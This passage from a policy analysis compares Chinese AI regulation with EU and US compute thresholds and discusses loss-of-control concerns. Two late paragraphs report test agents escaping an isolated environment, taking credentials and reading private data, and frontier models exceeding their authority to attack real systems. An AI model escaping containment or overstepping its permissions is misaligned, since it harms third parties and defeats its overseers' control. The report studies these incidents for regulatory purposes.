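Whether the Chinese rules cover downloadable weights depends on what counts as providing a service to the public. Publishing the weights probably does not count. A company that downloads them and opens a chatbot to the public is plainly a provider, and it would seem to need a full filing of its own if nobody has filed the model. Chinese regulators would therefore learn of the model through the companies that host it in China, but would not learn about people who run it on their own computers. The EU instead places its duties on the laboratory that trained the model.

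The 2024 scholars' draft would apply its stricter duties to the power-grid model because of where the model is used, if officials regard the grid's systems as critical information infrastructure. The model would probably also receive a high level under the draft grading standard, since a wrong decision could leave a city without electricity. Unlike these two drafts, the 2026 ethics measures bind the power company, and they could require expert re-review of the project.

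### Which gaps are real

The Chinese rules set no duties for large unreleased models. This is a gap, since someone could steal or misuse such a model before any public service exists, and ethics review by the company's own committee only partly addresses that risk. The gap mattered little while no Chinese developer was close to the largest training runs. It matters more now that ByteDance is pretraining a model that may be more than three times the size of Kimi K3, even if the company means to release it.

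Compute thresholds, by contrast, miss small models with many users. No plausible adjustment would fix this. The EU would have to lower its threshold more than a hundredfold, to below 9 × 10^22 FLOP, to include the companion chatbot, and would then also cover many harmless models. Other laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, and the EU's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the electricity supply.

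Both the foreign thresholds and China's filing rules can miss strong open models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If DeepSeek had published only the parameters of DeepSeek-V3 and run no chatbot, the model would have been below both foreign thresholds and probably outside China's filing rules. The European Commission could have designated it, and a Chinese ethics committee might have reviewed it, but only if somebody had decided that this particular model deserved attention.

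## Why Chinese rules use other criteria

Chinese officials do not seem to have publicly explained why their binding rules on AI services and research leave out training compute. Six explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. Officials, or the scholars who drafted model laws, have stated parts of the first five, but the link from their general principles to the absence of a compute threshold is always an inference. The scholars' drafts are unofficial, so their reasons are only indirect evidence of the CAC's reasoning.

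| Explanation | What officials or drafters have said | What others must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools inherited from online content | The CAC's remit led it to regulate services | This is why it did not use compute |
| Development first | Innovation has priority, and most companies need lighter duties | The state wants to spare its leading developers |
| Risk arises in use | Grading should follow the application scenario | Officials see no need for a compute test as well |
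| Room to adjust | Grading should change with the technology | Officials avoid numbers to keep their discretion |
| Scarce computing power | The state should increase the supply | Scarcity discouraged a compute threshold |
| Few very large models | Nothing | The question did not seem pressing |

### Tools inherited from online content

The CAC regulated online content before it regulated AI. When chatbots arrived, it extended its existing rules, which are based on how far a service can spread opinions or mobilize people. Because this reach depends little on the model behind the service, the AI rules don't include a test of the model's capability.

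Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University Law School, approves of this inheritance. In the July 2026 Legal Daily interview, Dai said that supervising social media, online games and e-commerce had given China a complete set of reusable tools. Han Xuzhi, a co-author of the 2024 scholars' draft, was more critical. In the Beihang symposium, Han wrote that the rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI address services because the CAC's functions are limited, and that a national law should also cover products such as surgical robots. Sheehan and Singer, writing from outside China, say that control over politically sensitive content is the core driver of the country's binding AI rules.

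The timing also fits this explanation. The CAC already had a familiar test when the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. President Biden's order introduced the first compute threshold two months later, so the CAC had no working example of one to follow.

Inheritance from earlier rules explains the 2023 rules better than the 2026 ones. In 2024 TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, proposed registering systems by their computing and reasoning capacities, so people close to the regulator had already looked beyond content. The industry ministry led the work on the 2026 ethics measures and had no need to copy the CAC's approach, yet the measures' list of projects for expert re-review does not mention compute either. By then the agencies knew about foreign thresholds but had not adopted them, perhaps deliberately.

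### Development first

A second explanation is competition with the United States. China is behind and wants to catch up, and legal duties slow companies down and cost them money. On this view, the state avoids a compute threshold because it would put those duties on the companies closest to the frontier.

In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), but also says that governance should start from preventing risks. In the symposium, Zhang Linghan quoted the saying that "not developing is the greatest insecurity", citing a report on Premier Li Qiang's 2023 meeting with German business representatives.

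Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, discuss what China can learn from the EU's AI Act in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*. They argue that strict rules suit the EU because it mostly buys AI from foreign companies and wants to protect its citizens from them, whereas China has its own AI industry that such rules could harm. They also claim that China's domestic market is too small to make strict rules work against foreign giants, which is odd because China has more than 1.1 billion internet users.

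The industry has also grown more valuable since they wrote. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) cites a study by MIT and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in which Chinese open-source models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American models. In November, the planning ministry promised faster AI legislation, along with transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision with some relief from the usual rules.

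The premise that a compute threshold would be a heavy burden is weak. Even the EU's threshold would have affected only about three Chinese companies by mid-2025, whereas more than 1,200 generative AI services have had to go through filing. A government that only wanted to regulate lightly might well have preferred the threshold.

Two of the drafters, Zhang and Cheng Ying, wanted a small class of heavily regulated AI so that everyone else could have lighter duties. Cheng was particularly worried about small firms. Surveys had found that they knew little about the existing rules, and she feared that equal treatment would favour large companies. She proposed simpler filing and cheaper testing for small firms, but did not ask for leniency towards the leading developers.

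A narrower version of this explanation fits the facts better. The state may be willing to burden hundreds of chatbot providers because it cares about content, yet hesitate to slow the few companies that compete with American laboratories. Sheehan and Singer judge that China currently gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. Their judgment supports the narrower version, but no official has said that leading developers should be exempt from duties because of their position.

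### Risk arises in use

The same model can write advertisements or advise a judge. If harm depends on how people use a model, and officials can see that use more easily than they can measure the model, the law should grade the use. This explanation has the clearest support from officials. TC260 puts the application scenario first among its grading factors, and Hangzhou's officials take the same view.

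Among scholars, Xu and Zhang Limei make the fullest case for other criteria. They would grade each application by the size of its audience, the maturity of the technology, the probability of an accident, how far the damage could spread and which rights it could harm. They would revise the grades as conditions change. A self-driving system, for example, might start as high-risk and drop to low-risk once the technology and the roads improve. They expect a fixed label like the EU's to hold the technology back long after the danger has fallen.

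However, in a passage on the duties of regulators, they also recommend safety standards that become stricter as models become more capable. They don't explain how this fits with grading by scenario. Regulators could combine the two by setting the acceptable level of risk for each scenario and testing more capable models more rigorously.

*全球人工智能治理的立法观察* (2026), a Wuhan University team's report for the World Internet Conference, describes current policy similarly. In its example, regulators assess medical diagnosis cautiously, while for software that inspects factory goods they mostly rely on monitoring afterwards. The team also writes that security assessments set "reasonable parameter thresholds" (合理的参数阈值). This phrase probably refers to something like test pass rates rather than model size, since the Chinese word for parameters also covers technical settings in general, and the Interim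 Measures and the safety standard contain no size limit.

Sun Xiaoxia, who leads the Zhejiang University drafting team, thinks that use alone is not a sufficient criterion. In his 2026 essay, he points out that the law already considers an actor's capacity when it does not hold a child responsible in the same way as an adult, because responsibility depends on understanding and control. He therefore wants an AI law to include technical ability and cognitive maturity among its basic criteria.

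Even so, the field of use determines what Sun would demand of a system:

| Field | Sun's requirement |
|---|---|
| Justice, education | Human judgment comes before efficiency |
| Medicine, driving, the military | Ability and understanding must both meet strict safety standards |
| Finance, public administration | Fairness, audits and proper procedure come before efficiency |
| Media, industry | Efficiency may come first, within limits on copyright, truthfulness and labour protection |

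Sun's argument supports grading models by capability but not by size. A small model that explains its diagnoses well could qualify for hospital work where a huge one that cannot explain them might fail.

Han made a different objection in the symposium. He argued that law governs human conduct and cannot govern a technology, so an AI law should regulate the development, provision and use of products and services, rather than divide its subject into algorithms, computing power and data. This argument still allows compute thresholds, because a duty to test any model above 10^25 FLOP regulates the developer's conduct, and compute only determines which developers have the duty. Han presumably accepts this, since the draft he co-wrote uses compute to help identify critical AI.

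A scenario-based approach has the most difficulty when a model does damage before anyone has given it a practical use. Zheng Youde describes one such case in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), a commentary for the business outlet Yicai. During an internal test of cyber skills at OpenAI, agents broke out of their isolated environment, entered Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and read some private data. The only scenario was the test itself, so a regulator who grades products would have had nothing to grade. Rules based on the model's capability, or even its compute, would have given regulators some reason to ask about the laboratory's precautions.

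### Room to adjust

AI changes faster than legislators can amend a law, so a numerical threshold fixed today may soon cover too many models or too few. On this view, it is better for the law to state a general criterion and let ministries set the details.

Several contributors to the symposium wanted that kind of law. Cheng and Zheng Zhifeng both used the phrase "better broad than detailed" (宜粗不宜细), and Zhang said dynamic grading would avoid treating every system alike. The current five-year plan shows the same preference. According to 凤凰网, it calls for exploring "trigger-based supervision" (触发式监管). The term usually means officials leave a new business alone until it crosses a safety line, so the trigger is typically something that happens after launch.

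Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University, doubts that China needs a comprehensive AI law. In the interview *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Fudan University, 2026), Yao recalls that other countries copied the EU's data protection regulation but took three or four years to draft their laws. By the time those laws took effect, the EU had begun to see faults in its own. Yao would rather improve existing Chinese measures in small, fast steps, though he also thinks the EU's risk tiers are worth trying.

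Flexibility has critics in China too, including Zhou Hui, who preferred the certainty of a negative list. Xu and Zhang Limei favour flexible grading, but complain that the existing provisions on it are so brief, and the standards so incomplete, that grading risks becoming a mere formality.

This explanation accounts for the lack of numerical thresholds much better than for the lack of compute criteria. A criterion can name compute without giving a figure, as Framework 1.0 and the 2024 scholars' draft did, and leave officials just as free. Numerical thresholds can also be flexible, since the EU and South Korea let officials revise theirs, and Chinese agencies can revise their user thresholds for AI companions. The stronger claim, that officials like vague criteria because they can then treat companies as they please, is an outsider's interpretation. It may be right, but the drafters' stated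 reason is that the technology changes quickly.

### Scarce computing power

American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. If computing power is scarce and the state is trying to get more of it to developers, a law that imposed extra duties on the heaviest users would work against that policy.

Plenty of evidence supports the first half of the argument. Cheng listed continued American pressure and fragile supply chains among the reasons for putting industrial support into an AI law, and noted that small firms are short of computing power and data. Zhi Zhenfeng, in the Legal Daily interview, put the free flow of data, algorithms and computing power first among the tasks for the next three to five years. In November 2026, the planning ministry likewise promised AI legislation together with support for all three.

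None of them gives scarcity as a reason to avoid a compute threshold, and a legislature can easily set a threshold while also trying to relieve scarcity. California's SB 53 combines its threshold with a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, and the 2024 scholars' draft also pursues both aims. A reporting duty would not reduce anyone's supply of chips. It might even help a government direct scarce chips to the most useful projects, because the government would learn who was planning the largest training runs.

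A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to get more out of each operation, and some Chinese models perform better than their compute would suggest. A compute threshold copied from abroad would classify these models as less advanced than they are. That would be a good reason for Chinese regulators to prefer capability tests, but they have not publicly given it.

### Few very large models

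The simplest explanation is that China probably had no model above 10^25 FLOP when the CAC drafted the Interim Measures, and legislators rarely write rules for things that do not exist in their country.

GLM-4, one of the four Chinese models above that level on Epoch AI's list, came out in January 2024 with an estimated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch found that compute for leading Chinese language models grew about 2.9-fold a year. Going back five months at that rate gives

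1.2 × 10^25 ÷ 2.9^(5/12) ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

for August 2023, when the Interim Measures took effect. This is only a rough figure, since compute does not grow smoothly and the estimate for GLM-4 is itself uncertain. But it suggests that a Chinese threshold at the EU's level would have covered nothing at the time.

A low number of large models makes a threshold less urgent but also easier to adopt. No official or drafter has given the low number as a reason for using other criteria, and the American order under Biden, which was aimed at future models, counts against it.

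This explanation has also weakened over time. Chinese developers have since very probably passed 10^25 FLOP, yet the ethics measures, the rules on AI companions and the draft grading standard, all from 2026, do not use compute. The lack of large models and the CAC's habits together explain the 2023 choice fairly well. The belief that risk arises in use explains the later rules more convincingly, since officials keep stating it and have built their grading schemes on it.

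### Uses in China, models in the West?

A popular summary of all this is that China regulates uses while the West regulates models. It is too simple on both sides.

Most of the EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI. The act bans some of them, such as social scoring and systems that exploit people's age or disability. For high-risk systems in fields such as employment, it imposes duties that include risk management, data governance and technical documentation. The compute threshold affects only a small number of general-purpose models. American law also has many rules for particular uses. The Wuhan team cites the rules for medical software, which require clinical validation for a diagnostic algorithm but not for a research tool.

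Chinese critics of the act disagree about whether it gives use too much weight or too little. Sun wants more attention to what systems can do, while Xu and Zhang Limei object that the act's fixed tiers ignore the particular setting in which a system is used. Both Sun's essay and their article leave out the act's separate class of models with systemic risk. That class shows that the EU did not rely on use alone.

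In China, generative AI filing applies partly to models, because services that call an already filed model avoid the full tests. TC260 grades risk partly by level of intelligence, and the 2024 scholars' draft names compute and parameters. Han wanted Chinese law to control the whole chain from development to use, whereas the EU's law mostly applies once a company puts a system on the market or into service.

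Yao rejects fixed national labels because a law reflects only one stage in a long process of bargaining. The EU, for example, proposed loosening its rules on training data in 2025, soon after gaining a reputation for strictness. Yao expects national approaches to converge in the long run but to stay fragmented for now, because each country puts its own interests first.

China and the EU both regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring tools and medical software. They differ most over powerful general-purpose models that nobody has yet put to a particular use. The EU and three American states give the developers of these models special duties. In China, the developer may need an ethics review, but no rule sets a level of compute or capability at which stricter duties begin.

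### Loss of control and the criteria in 2026

China's clearest rule on models themselves governs their export. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to the notice, 商务部 (2026), 23 of them concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Until the new catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministries exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

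In answers reprinted by the financial news site 金融界 (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that with the proposal China was following international practice and guarding against technology getting out of control or spreading improperly. China would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies, including the AI-driven generation of malicious code. That entry refers to a dangerous capability, regardless of model size.

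DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). An account affiliated with state television, cited in the article, said the proposed restrictions would not cover foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A company could therefore train a very powerful model, use it at home and sell access to it worldwide without registering. The ministries invited comments on technical "indicators" (指标) as well as on the scope of the list, so some entries evidently have measurable limits. But these limits apply to what a company may send abroad and add no safety duties for training or using a model in China.

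Concern about losing control of AI goes well beyond the commerce ministry. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers warn about. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping has stressed human control and that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has called for stronger AI security. It also describes work on concrete rules for agents, meant to keep users in charge of decisions.

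Chinese courts already give some legal weight to autonomy, a form of capability, although they consider it after the damage has occurred. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion on AI liability. Under the opinion, a provider of generative AI that exists only as software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care that developers and providers owe, relative to users. A company whose agent acts without supervision would have to take more care than one whose chatbot only drafts text.

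Hu Naying makes the most direct call for new criteria in *AI越界警示* (2026), an article for a Xinhua newspaper. Hu works on AI safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research institute. Hu says the institute's own tests reproduced a problem in which some frontier models, under certain conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu wants the state to grade models by capability and potential harm, and to strengthen independent testing of highly autonomous models before release. Developers would test again after a major update or after giving a model new tools or wider permissions.

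Hu's proposal begins with the model, and some of its duties would apply during development and testing. Hu would still have assessments consider the scenario, including which systems a model can reach, what it may do there and where people use it. If regulators adopted the proposal, they would fill much of the gap that scenario-based grading leaves.

Others are more cautious. Zheng Youde distinguishes what has happened in tests from what might happen in ordinary use, and treats the choice of policy as a separate question. He accepts that the breaches are real but argues that they don't justify a general halt to research. He also notes that the American companies issuing the warnings have kept racing to develop AI, and suspects that talk of safety may partly serve their competitive interests. He wants policymakers to consider the benefits lost when AI isn't developed or used, and cites a World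 Trade Organization simulation in which AI raises global output by 12 to 13% by 2040 under favourable conditions. A regulator who agreed with Zheng would probably tighten controls on behaviour already seen in tests, such as unauthorised access, before adding duties for every model above a certain size.

Official concern is therefore moving the criteria towards autonomy and dangerous capabilities, with little sign of a move towards compute. The change has gone furthest in export control and the court's commentary, while in domestic safety rules it is still mostly limited to proposals and voluntary standards. Hu's plan for testing before release would also need a way to decide which models are autonomous enough to require an outside examiner, preferably before the developer has finished them. Regulators could use a compute threshold for that first selection, but Hu does not suggest one.
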